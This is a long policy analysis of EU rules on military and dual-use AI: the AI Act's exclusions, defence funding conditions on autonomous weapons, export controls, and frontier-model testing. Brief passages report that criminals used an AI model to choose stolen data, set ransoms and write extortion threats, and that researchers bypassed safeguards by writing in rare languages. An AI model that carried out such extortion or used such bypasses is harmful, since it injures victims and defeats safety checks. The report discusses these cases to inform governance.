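Through common procurement standards, defence ministries could use their power as customers. A ministry needs no new EU law to refuse to pay for software that fails a test. Ministries could also require suppliers to keep training records in a form that a civilian regulator could inspect later, which would help the border police in the example. Gambula suggests building on EDSTAR, a European reference system for defence standards, and on the commitments that 26 member states have made under PESCO, a framework for developing military equipment together.

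These standards have limits too. EDSTAR mainly aims to make equipment work together, which does not show that the equipment can be used lawfully. As Gambula points out, each member state would still make the final decision. Ministries in a hurry may also see extra paperwork as dispensable, and EU policy is moving towards simpler procurement rules. In 2025 the Commission proposed that the EU's defence procurement directive should no longer apply to supply and service contracts below €900,000, which could exempt a good deal of software.

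National rules have the firmest legal basis because governments may regulate their own armed forces. A national law could cover the use of military AI as well as its purchase, and a parliament could demand reports from the defence ministry. But 27 sets of rules would raise costs for companies and make joint operations harder. Countries with small ministries might have no rules, and each government would oversee its own compliance.

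Procurement standards look like the most useful first step toward keeping poorly documented military software from reaching civilian users. They cannot replace law on the use of force, which for now has to come from national governments or international treaties.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to simplify the AI Act. The European Parliament approved the agreed text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), less than a week before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

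*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the legislators delayed those rules because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The legislators also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and softened the duty to train staff in AI. They left the wording of the military exclusion unchanged, but the omnibus still matters for military technology because it gives companies 16 more months to sell systems to police and border forces before the high-risk duties begin.

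A separate omnibus covers defence. The Commission proposed it in June 2025, and the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement a year later, according to EPRS's *Omnibus V* (2026), a note by the Parliament's research service. Ministers gave final approval on 9 October 2026, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Simplification* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU defence laws promise speed, collaboration, and industrial growth* (2026) describes the package as two regulations and a directive that simplify procurement, speed up permits and ease transfers of defence products within the EU.

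None of this brings military AI under the AI Act. The Council of the EU's *Offer letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026) lists the five laws that one of the regulations amends, four on chemicals and one on the European Defence Fund. The European Commission had seen no need to change the AI Act for defence, since the Act already left out exclusively military systems. But it reminded governments that they could set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI under a regulator's supervision. Purely military systems are exempt anyway, so the sandboxes are mainly useful to companies that also want to sell to civilian customers.

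The Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 encourages such companies and makes defence a priority sector. It offers about €1 billion to support AI in industry and public services. The strategy has no legal force and does not change the exclusion of military systems. It matters because the Commission now promotes military AI through the same policy as AI for hospitals and farms.

If the strategy succeeds, more companies will develop one product for both civilian and military markets, and fewer systems will be "exclusively" military. The AI Act would then cover more of the products that armies buy, at least in their civilian versions. The Act would still not apply when armies use or modify those products, and the Commission would be helping to pay for systems whose military use it cannot regulate.

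## Keeping civilian AI from being misused in conflict

Armed groups, criminals and intelligence services can misuse AI that companies developed for office workers, chemists or farmers. This can happen without any military purchase, so rules on military AI would not prevent it. The EU has three tools against such misuse: duties for companies that make the most capable AI models, export controls, and a small project that teaches AI researchers to anticipate harmful uses of their work.

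### How civilian AI can endanger peace

Misuse is the deliberate use of a technology in a way its creators did not intend and would find harmful. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) gives an example of political manipulation from Slovakia. Just before the 2023 parliamentary election, when parties were supposed to stay out of the media, an AI-generated recording spread online. In it, the pro-European candidate appeared to discuss election fraud. He denied it was real, but lost to a candidate friendlier to Russia. Researchers still disagree about whether the recording affected the result, and nobody has firmly established that Russia helped make it.

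AI also lets people with little technical skill carry out cyberattacks that once required a trained team. In August 2025 the American company Anthropic reported that criminals had used its model Claude to steal personal data and extort the victims. The model chose which data to take, set the ransoms and wrote the threats. A hostile government could use similar methods against a hospital or a power company.

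Experts disagree more about chemical and biological weapons. AI researchers worry that models make specialised knowledge easier to obtain, and one experiment showed that generative AI could design new toxic molecules. Biosecurity specialists reply that an attacker also needs money, practical ability and the intent to cause harm, and that biological weapons were neither easy nor cheap for past state programmes to produce. Much of their evidence dates from 2024 and early 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. That evidence is therefore less reassuring about access to knowledge, although the practical obstacles remain.

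Hardware and published research can also be used in war. The Chinese drone maker DJI opposes any military use of its products, but soldiers have used them on a massive scale in Ukraine. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) describes how Ukrainian manufacturers build attack drones with Betaflight, a free flight-control program. The Islamic State group also used commercial drones and open-source software. Righetti and Boulanin point out that military use is not always misuse. EU governments support Ukraine's defence, so they are unlikely to want to stop every civilian drone from reaching a battlefield.

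Boulanin and colleagues asked experts to rate their concern about each kind of misuse from 0 to 5. Fourteen of 15 respondents gave political misuse the highest score, 9 of 15 gave it to cyberattacks, and 1 of 14 gave it to physical attacks. The group was small, and the researchers found that respondents' fields influenced their ratings.

### Duties for the most capable models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. A model normally falls into this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold.

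Since 2 August 2025, providers of these models have had to test them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The Act leaves the methods open, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. According to Bruun and colleagues, the Code directs providers to assess four risks by default:

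- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer control, modify or shut down a model
- harmful manipulation

The Code does not cover the diversion of drones and other hardware, because it applies to models.

A company can assess a model's knowledge of weapons with a benchmark, a set of test questions written by specialists. It can also hire experts to try to draw out dangerous answers, a method called red-teaming. Depending on the results, the company might remove sensitive material from the training data, block certain answers, check users' identities or watch for suspicious use.

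Boulanin and colleagues describe several weaknesses in these methods. A benchmark can mislead if the answers were in the model's training data. When OpenAI tested two early language models, it concentrated on malicious software and political deception, but users also produced spam for a dubious medical product and racist role-play. Other researchers got around safeguards by using languages that were rare in a model's training data. A company that tests mainly in English could therefore miss failures in smaller EU languages such as Maltese.

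It is also hard to decide how much risk is too much. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has pointed out that it is difficult to define when a model "significantly" helps someone develop a biological weapon. Boulanin and colleagues consider the Code's guidance too general to settle such questions, so two companies could follow it and reach different decisions about similar models.

Bruun and colleagues report that by January 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the Code. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers the four risks. Meta refused to sign, citing "legal uncertainties", and no Chinese company had signed.

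Meta and the Chinese companies must still obey the Act if they offer such models in the EU, but they have to show compliance another way. Their absence matters because Meta and several Chinese companies have published the weights of powerful models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model and remove its safeguards, and the company can't monitor these users or recall the copies.

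The Code is voluntary and carries no financial penalties, as Boulanin and colleagues note, but the duties in the Act are binding. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers, up to the same maximum as for high-risk systems. It can also demand information, evaluate models itself and order companies to withdraw them from the market. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had its full powers for only four months, and a serious investigation might take longer than that, so a lack of fines so far would not be evidence of failure.

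A clearer sign of failure would be an attack using a model whose provider had judged that risk acceptable. It would also be a bad sign if risk assessments never led a company to delay, restrict or change a release. Binding duties are still worth having because voluntary commitments can weaken under competition. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google and Anthropic reportedly released their own products sooner than planned.

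### Export controls and their limits

The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021 covers goods, software and technical knowledge that have both civilian and military uses. Its main list, Annex I, has ten categories, including electronics, sensors and aircraft, and usually sets technical thresholds. It covers, for example, civilian drones designed to fly beyond the operator's sight for at least an hour, but many cheaper drones fall below the thresholds. A company needs a licence to export a listed item from the EU, but most listed items can move freely between member states.

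The list largely follows agreements among supplier states, including the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods. The Commission usually updates it about once a year. The 2025 update took effect on 15 November 2025 and added quantum computers, more equipment for making semiconductors, some advanced computing components, and machines that synthesise peptides (short chains of amino acids). The Wassenaar Arrangement's members, which include Russia, had not reached consensus on some of these additions. The update did not add general-purpose AI models.

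An unlisted item can still need a licence under Article 4, the catch-all clause. The clause applies to items that may be intended for:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that could deliver them
- military use in a country under an arms embargo
- use as parts for military goods that someone exported without permission

The national authority can require a licence by telling an exporter that one of these purposes is likely. An exporter that already knows of such a purpose must inform the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

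Suppose a trader orders 500 small drones and says they are for the army of a country under embargo. The manufacturer must report this even if the drones are not on the list. If the trader instead says they are for farmers, the manufacturer may suspect nothing. The clause therefore works best when companies check their customers and intelligence services share what they know.

National authorities, not the Commission, grant the licences. They consider the likely use, the risk of diversion and the EU's criteria for arms exports. For less sensitive sales, general authorisations let companies export certain items to close partners without applying each time. An authority that refuses a licence informs the others, and for the next three years any of them must consult it before approving essentially the same sale. As with arms exports, governments can judge the same risk differently. They can also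 add their own controls, as the Netherlands did in 2023 for advanced chip-making machines.

EU export controls suit machines better than AI models. Sending controlled software abroad electronically counts as an export, but the control list does not include the weights of general-purpose models. The catch-all clause for unlisted items might apply to a particular transfer, but an authority would first have to know about the transfer. Customs officers can inspect physical goods but have no practical way to notice a file crossing a border. The United States introduced a control on the weights of the most advanced unpublished models in January 2025 and dropped it in May, before companies had to comply.

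A customer abroad can use a model on a European cloud server without receiving its weights, so it is doubtful that the provider has exported the model. An answer containing controlled technical information might count as an export, but no authority could check millions of conversations. The provider is better placed to prevent misuse, since it can verify customers, monitor their requests and close accounts.

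The controls do not cover basic scientific research or technology in the public domain, meaning technology available without restrictions on passing it on. If a university publishes software for coordinating a swarm of drones, an armed group can download it.

When export controls on hardware fail, the evidence can turn up on the battlefield, as in Ukraine, where investigators have repeatedly found European and American components in Russian missiles and drones. A copied AI model leaves no such physical evidence, so a low number of known violations would be poor evidence that controls on software work. Export controls can also provoke a political reaction. After the United States restricted exports of AI chips, China's response included a UN General Assembly resolution critical of multilateral export controls.

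### Training AI researchers to anticipate misuse

Software is hard to control at the border, so the EU has also tried to reach the people who create it. The European External Action Service's *Promoting Responsible Innovation in AI for Peace and Security* (2022) proposed a project for students, teachers and companies. It argued that algorithms and data are hard to control because they are intangible and change quickly, and that many civilian researchers do not know how others could misuse their work. "Responsible innovation" here means looking for possible harms during research and development and addressing them before release.

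The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on Union support for the implementation of a project* (2022) provided €1,782,285.71 over 36 months, less than 2% of the budget of the EU's new scheme for small defence firms. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) ran the project with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They had to submit quarterly reports, which the Council would use to evaluate the project. The Council specified that the project was not intended to create new standards or regulation.

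The project held five workshops, four for students and a final one that also included researchers and teachers (UNODA, *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks*, 2025).

| Place | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Malmö | 16–17 November 2023 | 24 students from 17 countries |
| Tallinn | 14–15 February 2024 | 18 young AI practitioners from 13 countries |
| Lisbon | 6–7 June 2024 | 18 young AI practitioners (eight women and ten men) from 11 countries |
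| Brussels | 20–21 November 2024 | Master's and PhD students; UNODA gives no total |
| New York | 8–9 May 2025 | AI researchers, teachers and students; UNODA gives no total |

The first three workshops trained 60 people. In one exercise, some participants looked for ways to misuse a technology while others tried to prevent the misuse. The slides in UNODA's *Responsible AI for Peace and Security* present a three-step method. Students first map what could go wrong. They then decide whether to accept the risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else or abandon the work. Finally, they choose a specific measure, such as a technical safeguard or a limit on who receives the work.

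The project also produced podcasts, a blog and a handbook for teachers to use in their courses, which UNODA and SIPRI launched in July 2025. SIPRI published the main report, by Boulanin and colleagues, that November. It drew on the workshops and on seven expert dialogues, two public panels, six industry roundtables and four roundtables with university staff. More than 200 experts contributed to the project.

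This output is close to what the EEAS proposed, except in geographical reach. The plan was to pair an EU university with one from another region for each student workshop, and one of those regions was Africa. All four workshops took place in EU cities, and Egypt is the only African country UNODA lists among the participants' countries for the first three. In October 2025 UNODA asked to extend the project until 31 March 2026 at no extra cost. The Council of the European Union attributed the request to considerable difficulty in ensuring adequate diversity.

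There is much less evidence that the project changed how anyone works. The EEAS promised surveys before and after the activities to demonstrate their value, but neither UNODA's account of the workshops nor SIPRI's report includes any results. Such surveys would in any case mostly measure what people had learned by the end of the event. UNODA and SIPRI also selected students partly for their motivation, so many may already have been unusually careful.

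Boulanin and colleagues name New York University, Delft, Umeå and Tallinn as universities that have tried to make ethics and responsible innovation a regular part of technical education. Three of the four worked with the project, but Boulanin and colleagues do not credit the project with these efforts. The organisers may have chosen universities that were already interested.

According to the report, students and small companies often had only a superficial understanding of how their work could affect peace and security. Small companies, which make up most of the European AI industry, said they rarely treated dual-use risks as a top priority and asked for simple checklists. Some researchers reportedly published their work without consulting their university's review board, even when they were required to.

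Boulanin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that responsible innovation could prevent or reduce most of the risks they describe. This seems too optimistic. They ran the project themselves and did not test the claim. Careful researchers also cannot restrain a government that develops its own tools for cyberattacks. The evidence they collected better supports their other conclusion, that self-regulation will not be enough.

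The project will have failed if former participants publish their work just as their colleagues do and few universities use the handbook. UNODA could assess the effect on participants by contacting them after two or three years and comparing them with applicants it did not select. The strongest evidence of success would be specific decisions, such as a researcher's decision to withhold a dangerous component or a company's decision to redesign a product.

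### Whether controls slow open research

Researchers have good reasons to fear restrictions on open work. Published code lets others check results and helps small laboratories build on the work of large ones. Righetti and Boulanin, who received support from the EU project, think closing research indiscriminately would be "a very damaging response". Restrictions could also deepen resentment in countries that already lack access to advanced AI.

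The AI Act places little direct burden on academic research. It exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and few universities could afford to train a model above the systemic-risk threshold. The indirect burden could be greater if companies kept openly published models out of Europe to avoid the rules. European researchers would then lose convenient access to these models, while people elsewhere could still misuse them.

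Export controls can affect research more directly, despite the exemptions. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing a study of bird flu. He received the licence but challenged the requirement. A court upheld it in 2013, and an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether publication required a licence. A researcher who is unsure whether an exemption applies may delay publication or avoid a subject altogether. Clear advice from national authorities would make this less likely without weakening the controls.

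The UNODA–SIPRI project imposes no restrictions, but the practices it recommends take time, and universities seldom reward researchers for caution. Righetti and Boulanin propose choosing among degrees of openness. A team could publish its theory and results but give working code only to people who identify themselves and explain how they plan to use it. Companies that synthesise genes already check customers this way. A team could also release its work in stages or leave out a few dangerous details, as the scientists who ran the toxic-molecule experiment did.

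These compromises also have drawbacks. Outsiders find it harder to repeat an experiment without the full code, and well-known laboratories may get access more easily than unknown ones. Righetti and Boulanin also warn that companies or governments could use screening as an excuse to restrict access to research. The case for restriction is strongest for work that has not been released, is ready to use and could cause great harm. It is weak for software such as Betaflight, because armed groups already have copies and a new restriction would mainly burden researchers and hobbyists.

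## Setting conditions on defence funding and on the EU's own missions

The AI Act does not apply to purely military systems, but no company is entitled to EU defence money. The EU can therefore refuse to fund a weapon even if it could not forbid a member state to build it. Companies that take a grant from the European Defence Fund (EDF) accept its conditions for the whole project, even if the EU covers only part of the cost. In the 2025 round, the average project had 18 organisations from nine countries, according to a European Commission factsheet, so a single condition can apply to many firms.

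The Fund's size limits this influence. It awards about €1 billion a year, while EU members spent about €343 billion on defence in 2024. A company that dislikes the conditions can look for a national contract instead.

### The money and the share for AI

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021), which established the Fund, now sets its budget for 2021 to 2027 at €9.453 billion, one third for research and two thirds for development. This includes a €1.5 billion increase that the EU later earmarked for the European defence industry programme (EDIP) (EPRS, 2025), which leaves about €8 billion for the Fund's own projects. The 2025 round involved 634 organisations from 26 member states, Norway and Ukraine, according to CSDS (2026), a research centre in Brussels.

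Spending on AI cannot be measured precisely because AI is now a component of many drones, sensors and cyber defence tools. The law reserves between 4% and 8% of the budget, or roughly €380 million to €760 million, for disruptive technologies, but these also include fields such as quantum computing. The narrowest count covers four projects specifically on AI, which received about €25.6 million in the 2021 round (Shephard Media's *European Commission allocates over €25.5 million to AI projects*), or about 2% of the money awarded that year. The share for all work involving AI was certainly higher.

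One of the four, IntSen2, uses AI to interpret satellite images. CMS's *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026), an overview by a law firm, describes two more recent projects. AIDA develops software agents that respond to cyberattacks, partly without human help, and Small UAS is building a swarm of ten drones that can fly further and survive longer. Defence Industry Europe's *European Commission allocates €1.07 billion to 57 defence projects* reports that STRATUS, a project from the 2025 round, will protect drone swarms against cyberattacks and has a Ukrainian subcontractor. As described, none of these projects is developing a weapon that chooses human targets, although an army could arm a swarm later.

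### From call to grant

Each year, before any company applies, the Commission drafts a work programme that sets the topics, and a committee of national representatives votes on it. If the committee delivers no opinion, the Commission cannot adopt the draft. Governments that are uneasy about autonomous weapons can therefore try to keep them off the list of topics. Topics excluded this way would not appear in the statistics on refused projects.

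Companies then submit proposals. Normally at least three organisations from three countries must apply together. No country outside the scheme may control any of them unless that organisation's own government vouches for it. A consortium that wants to build or test a prototype must also show that at least two countries intend to buy the product or use the technology.

The Commission first checks whether each proposal is eligible, and applies the clause on autonomous weapons at this stage. It then assesses the proposals on criteria such as innovation, competitiveness and cross-border cooperation. As of December 2025, before the defence omnibus amended the law again, none of the award criteria concerned human control or the protection of civilians. A team that gives the operator better information about a target gets credit for it only if the evaluators count it as innovation.

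The ethics review starts with a self-assessment by the applicants. *The European Defence Fund* (Turek, 2024), a paper for the campaign group Article 36 by a lawyer at the European Parliament, describes the questions about AI. Applicants must explain which of a weapon's functions will be autonomous and whether AI could make the weapon indiscriminate. If the AI supports human decisions, they must also explain how people will keep meaningful control over the most important parts of the process. They also have to explain how the people affected will learn that AI is involved, a question that seems to come from civilian research.

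Commission officials and independent experts screen the answers before anyone signs a grant agreement. Proposals that raise serious issues get a fuller assessment. The Commission must reject any proposal it considers ethically unacceptable and must write conditions into the agreement for sensitive work.

The grant can cover all the costs of research but normally only 20% of the cost of a prototype and 80% of the cost of testing. Bonuses, such as those for including small firms, can raise the EU's share by up to 35 percentage points. Governments or companies pay the rest. The EU can therefore set conditions for a prototype while paying a fifth of its cost, but the companies may also develop a more autonomous version at their own expense.

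During a project, the Commission monitors progress and reports to the Parliament and the Council every year. The official indicators cover participants, patents and jobs, among other things, but none measures human control. The EU does not own the products of development projects, and the law leaves decisions on arms exports to the member states. Once a project has ended, the funding clause would not stop a government from paying the same company to remove the need for an operator's approval.

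### What the clause on autonomous weapons bars

Article 10(6) bars the Fund from paying to develop lethal autonomous weapons that strike humans "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over which targets they select and engage. The EU may still pay for "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes". The article also excludes any product that international law prohibits.

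The Parliament put the clause into the law. The Commission's original proposal contained only a recital, under which eligibility would depend on how international law developed. According to Turek, the Parliament first wanted to exclude weapons without meaningful human control over "selecting and attacking individual targets". The final version is narrower, because it applies only to strikes against humans and requires only that control be possible.

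Both changes are open to interpretation. The clause does not cover an autonomous weapon aimed at an unoccupied radar. A strike on a tank is less clear because the tank has a crew, and a company could describe the strike as an attack on the vehicle or on the people inside. Lawmakers also left "meaningful" undefined, so officials in Brussels face the question of what counts as meaningful, which has divided the Geneva talks for years.

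The exception for countermeasures matters only for defensive systems that might hit people, such as an automatic gun guarding a base. A broad reading of "countermeasures" could exempt such a gun. Interceptors that shoot down missiles or drones do not strike humans, so the clause would not exclude them even without the exception.

Turek calls the regulation the first binding act adopted at international level to address autonomy in weapons, and stresses that all 27 governments voted for it. Some of them accepted the phrase "meaningful human control" in this law even though they have opposed it in global talks. The vote is better evidence that governments will accept the phrase in a funding law than that they agree on its meaning, because they were voting on a whole fund worth billions of euros. A government that wanted the money had little reason to reject the fund over one sentence.

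### One munition in two versions

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose firms from Finland, Italy and Poland apply for EDF money to develop one with software that recognises soldiers and armoured vehicles.

In the first version, the software marks a suspected target on a screen, and the munition attacks only if an operator approves. This version should be eligible for funding, but reviewers would still need to know how clear the picture is, how many munitions one person supervises and how long that person has to decide. They should also ask what the munition does when the enemy jams the radio link, because if it chooses a target itself instead of breaking off the attack, the operator loses control and it becomes a fully autonomous weapon.

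In the second version, the operator chooses an area and a time limit, and the munition finds and attacks targets without further human approval. If the targets are soldiers, the project should be ineligible. The firms could reply that the operator exercised meaningful control beforehand by choosing a small area without civilians. The EU's support for "context-appropriate" control in Geneva lends some support to this argument. But the clause requires control over the decisions to select and engage targets, and the software makes both decisions here.

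A munition that can switch between an autonomous mode and one that requires approval is harder to judge. It arguably offers the "possibility" of control because an operator can choose the mode that requires approval. The stricter reading relies on the words "when carrying out strikes": once the army has selected the autonomous mode, nobody can control the individual strike. This reading fits the purpose of the clause better, because under the looser one a maker could qualify almost any weapon by adding a switch that no army had to use. Turek recommended in 2024 that EDF officials explain in international talks how they apply the test.

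### Whether the newer programmes carry the same clause

EDIP and the Council's draft for the next budget use different wording. SAFE (Security Action for Europe), which lets governments borrow cheaply through the EU to buy military equipment, is by far the largest source of money and has no such clause.

| Programme | Money | Condition on autonomous weapons | Second munition, used against soldiers |
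|---|---|---|---|
| EDF, 2021–27 | About €8 billion in grants for research and development | Possibility of meaningful human control in strikes against humans | Probably excluded |
| EDIP, to 2027 | €1.5 billion in grants, mainly for production and joint purchases | Responsible human chain of command; lawful use possible | Probably allowed if a commander is responsible |
| SAFE, payments to 2030 | €150 billion in loans for purchases | None | Allowed unless international law prohibits it |
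| European Competitiveness Fund, from 2028 (Council position) | Under negotiation | Same wording as EDIP | Probably allowed on the same terms |

The EU published the EDIP regulation on 29 December 2025, according to Heuking's *New EDIP Regulation 2025/2643* (2026). The regulation provides no money for lethal autonomous weapons unless they remain within a "responsible chain of human command and control" and forces can use them lawfully under humanitarian law. The text published by the Council of the EU has no exception for defensive systems and is not limited to strikes against humans, so it is broader than the EDF clause in these respects.

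The wording is weaker on the central point, because a commander who orders the launch of the second munition and answers for the result is part of a responsible chain of command, even though no person approves the individual target. It closely resembles a guiding principle on accountability that the Geneva expert group adopted in 2019. Governments that dislike the phrase "meaningful human control" can easily accept this wording, because every regular army has a chain of command.

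For SAFE, the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1106* (2025) contains only a recital noting that existing prohibitions in international law still apply. The strictest rule on AI products, meant to reduce reliance on foreign suppliers, is that the contractor must be able to change their design without permission from a country outside the scheme. A government could meet this condition and still buy a munition that attacks without an operator's approval. According to Oxford Analytica, the Commission had allocated the whole €150 billion to 19 member states by 9 September 2025, with the largest share, 29.2%, going to Poland.

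The gap may be partly due to the Council adopting SAFE under an emergency power that does not require the consent of the Parliament, which had put the clause into the EDF. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Parliament did vote on EDIP and accepted the weaker wording there. SAFE also finances purchases for national armies, where governments guard their freedom more closely than in joint research.

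The older clause may soon disappear. On 16 June 2026 ministers agreed most of their position on the European Competitiveness Fund, which would replace the EDF in the budget for 2028 to 2034. The Council of the EU's *Regulation establishing European Competitiveness Fund (ECF)* (2026) would repeal the EDF law and apply the EDIP wording to research and development as well. According to the European Parliament's *European Competitiveness Fund*, the Parliament decides on the new fund on an equal footing with the Council, so it can press for the stronger condition. More money could be at stake than under the current budget, since a draft report by two MEPs proposed €13 billion for defence research and innovation, according to Science|Business.

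### Whether the screening has stopped anything

There appears to be no public record of a project being refused or redesigned under the clause. ENAAT (2025), a European network of groups that oppose the arms trade, reports that the Commission excluded no company from the 2021 round, and ENAAT doubts that officials check seriously. That figure covers only exclusions under the EU's general financial rules, so it does not show how many projects failed the ethics review or had to change.

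The lack of known cases is hard to interpret. Applicants may have left out autonomous attack modes in advance, or reviewers may have accepted whatever applicants told them. Governments may also choose topics that do not call for such weapons.

ENAAT objects most strongly to the self-assessments, which it calls "a box-ticking exercise". Applicants who want the grant decide how to describe their own system. ENAAT adds that the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, and several members of the Parliament have raised concerns about the transparency of the ethics checks.

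IEU Monitoring (2024), a news site, published what appears to be the Commission's reply to concerns of this kind. The reply points out that the Fund cannot finance the weapons named in the clause, that projects must comply with the law and ethical principles, and that the Commission runs an ethics procedure. It also argues that AI can protect soldiers during dangerous tasks. The reply describes the rules and the hopes behind them, but critics were asking how officials apply the rules.

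ENAAT understates the law's safeguard against relying on self-assessment, because independent experts have to review the applicants' claims. But those experts work largely from information the applicants supply, and the Commission recruits some of them from defence ministries and defence companies. The Commission must exclude anyone with a conflict of interest, but outsiders cannot check whether it does, because the law keeps the list of experts secret. The Council's draft for the next budget would also keep the list secret.

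There is good reason to keep the experts' names secret, since foreign intelligence services might approach people who read confidential weapons proposals, but that reason does not apply to totals. The Commission could publish how many proposals each year went to a full ethics assessment, how many it rejected and how many it changed, without identifying a company or a weapon. The EDF law already requires the ethics procedures to be "as transparent as possible" and orders the Commission to cover them in its interim evaluation of the Fund. The European Commission's *From AI to Quantum* (2025) calls for industry to deliver new technologies faster and at scale. This leaves less time for careful review, which makes such figures more useful.

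### The military roadmap and the European Defence Agency

The EU also has to decide how to use AI in its own missions. The military advice on an AI roadmap, which the European External Action Service circulated in May 2025, proposes three phases:

1. Staff assess threats, choose pilot projects and agree on common data standards.
2. The EU supports flagship projects through the EDF and PESCO, revises military concepts to cover AI, and works with other countries.
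3. Missions and operations adopt AI throughout, and the EU updates its legal and procurement rules.

The officers left the timetable to the EEAS. The published version omits the technical annex, so outsiders cannot see which systems the officers meant.

The flagship projects begin in the second phase, but the legal and procurement rules change only in the third, when missions are already adopting the technology. By then, companies will have fixed many design choices, such as what the operator sees and what records the system keeps. Rules drafted during the first phase could influence those choices. Until new rules are in place, the EDF clause would at least apply to any flagship project the Fund supports.

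The Military Committee was also uneasy about relying on commercial AI, noting that civilian firms largely drive the development of generative AI, which leaves an important military technology mostly outside government control. It wanted clear boundaries between civilian and military AI where possible, and export controls that include categories of dual-use AI. It did not consider systems inside closed military networks to be dual-use. That distinction is helpful for an army's own network but less so for the underlying model, which the developer may also sell to banks and hospitals.

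The treaties leave the cost of equipment for military operations abroad to the member states, so the EU cannot simply attach conditions to that equipment. But ministers in the Council approve the operation plan and the rules of engagement, so they could require a person to approve every strike in an EU-led operation, even if a participating army's own rules allow weapons more autonomy. All participating governments would then have to agree on what counts as approval.

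The European Defence Agency could help with that definition. Its 2025 white paper on trustworthy AI already gives defence ministries common terms and a way to classify systems, and the Military Committee wants the agency to support EU-wide standards that match NATO's. The agency is also an observer on the committee that oversees the EDF, and the Commission can ask for its expertise when checking governments' plans for SAFE loans. Under the Council's draft for the next budget, the results of the agency's technology groups could feed into defence research projects.

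None of this gives the agency a veto over a grant or a purchase. Its definitions would matter more if the Commission put them into the EDF questionnaire, so that every applicant had to describe human control in the same terms. Reviewers could then compare companies' answers and spot vague ones more easily.

### AI in civilian missions

The EU's civilian missions advise police forces, train judges and monitor tense borders. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in the European Union's Civilian Common Security and Defence*, a study for an EU training project, Levantino and Stroppa (2026) count 13 of them, in places including Ukraine, Kosovo, Iraq and Somalia. They expect AI to help missions act before a crisis grows and to support planning, daily operations and evaluation. Their exploratory study draws on research about education and on experience from fields such as disaster management,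 so it identifies plausible uses without testing them in missions.

AI could help EU missions give early warning of conflict, but gaps in their data could make the warnings unreliable. The monitoring mission in Georgia patrols near the breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, and software could search years of patrol reports for signs that tension is rising around a village. But the monitors cannot enter the two regions, so their reports cover only the area outside them. A program trained on these reports might treat the lack of reports from inside the regions as a sign of calm. Levantino and Stroppa warn that good data are scarce in crises and that incomplete data can lead to unfair results for the people affected.

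Satellite images could fill some of the gaps by revealing new fences or military posts, and analysts could combine the images with messages from local residents. Organisations already use AI in humanitarian work to process large amounts of information from many sources. A mission that did the same would hold sensitive data about people in dangerous places. If an armed group obtained the messages, it could identify residents who had spoken to the EU.

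Using AI for training carries less immediate risk. Instructors could use it to write exercises, simulate a negotiation with a local official or adapt a course to what each trainee already knows. Levantino and Stroppa warn that simulations can make real missions seem more predictable than they are. Staff who rely on the software for every assessment may also lose the skills to notice when it is wrong.

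As their main safeguard, Levantino and Stroppa want missions to comply with human rights law and, where they apply, with the AI Act and the EU's data protection rules. The Act's military exclusion should rarely apply to civilian missions, although some may raise questions of national security. Levantino and Stroppa also want each use to match the risks of the system involved, and they warn that many staff know too little about AI.

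These safeguards need practical rules before they can help a police adviser in Mogadishu or Baghdad. A mission could forbid staff to enter witnesses' names into commercial chatbots, require analysts to check every warning against its original sources, and keep a record of warnings that proved false. The EU can impose such rules on civilian missions more easily than it can impose rules on soldiers, because civilian missions work under its own chain of command and its budget covers most of their common costs. A sensible first test would run an early-warning tool alongside a mission's analysts for a year and compare both sets of warnings with what happened.

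## Building confidence between states: what the expert workshops proposed

The EU can set rules for its own market, funds and missions, but not for the armed forces of Russia or China. Confidence-building measures (CBMs) can involve such rivals, because a state can take part without giving up a weapon or accepting another state's laws. Most are voluntary steps that reduce the risk that one government will mistake another's accident or exercise for an attack.

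### Origins and types

The best-known measures date from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a direct communications link in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken dangerously long to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. In 1975, 35 states agreed in Helsinki to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. In 1986 they lowered the threshold to 13,000 and accepted inspections on the ground.

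In *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, Romansky (2025) explains that governments first used confidence-building measures (CBMs) alongside arms control for weapons of mass destruction and later extended them to new technologies. Governments have never agreed on a definition, but Romansky distinguishes two types. Capability-based measures concern what states possess, and can include exchanging figures on missiles, limiting the spread of a technology or letting inspectors check a declaration. Behaviour-based measures, such as crisis hotlines and regular talks, concern what governments and commanders do.

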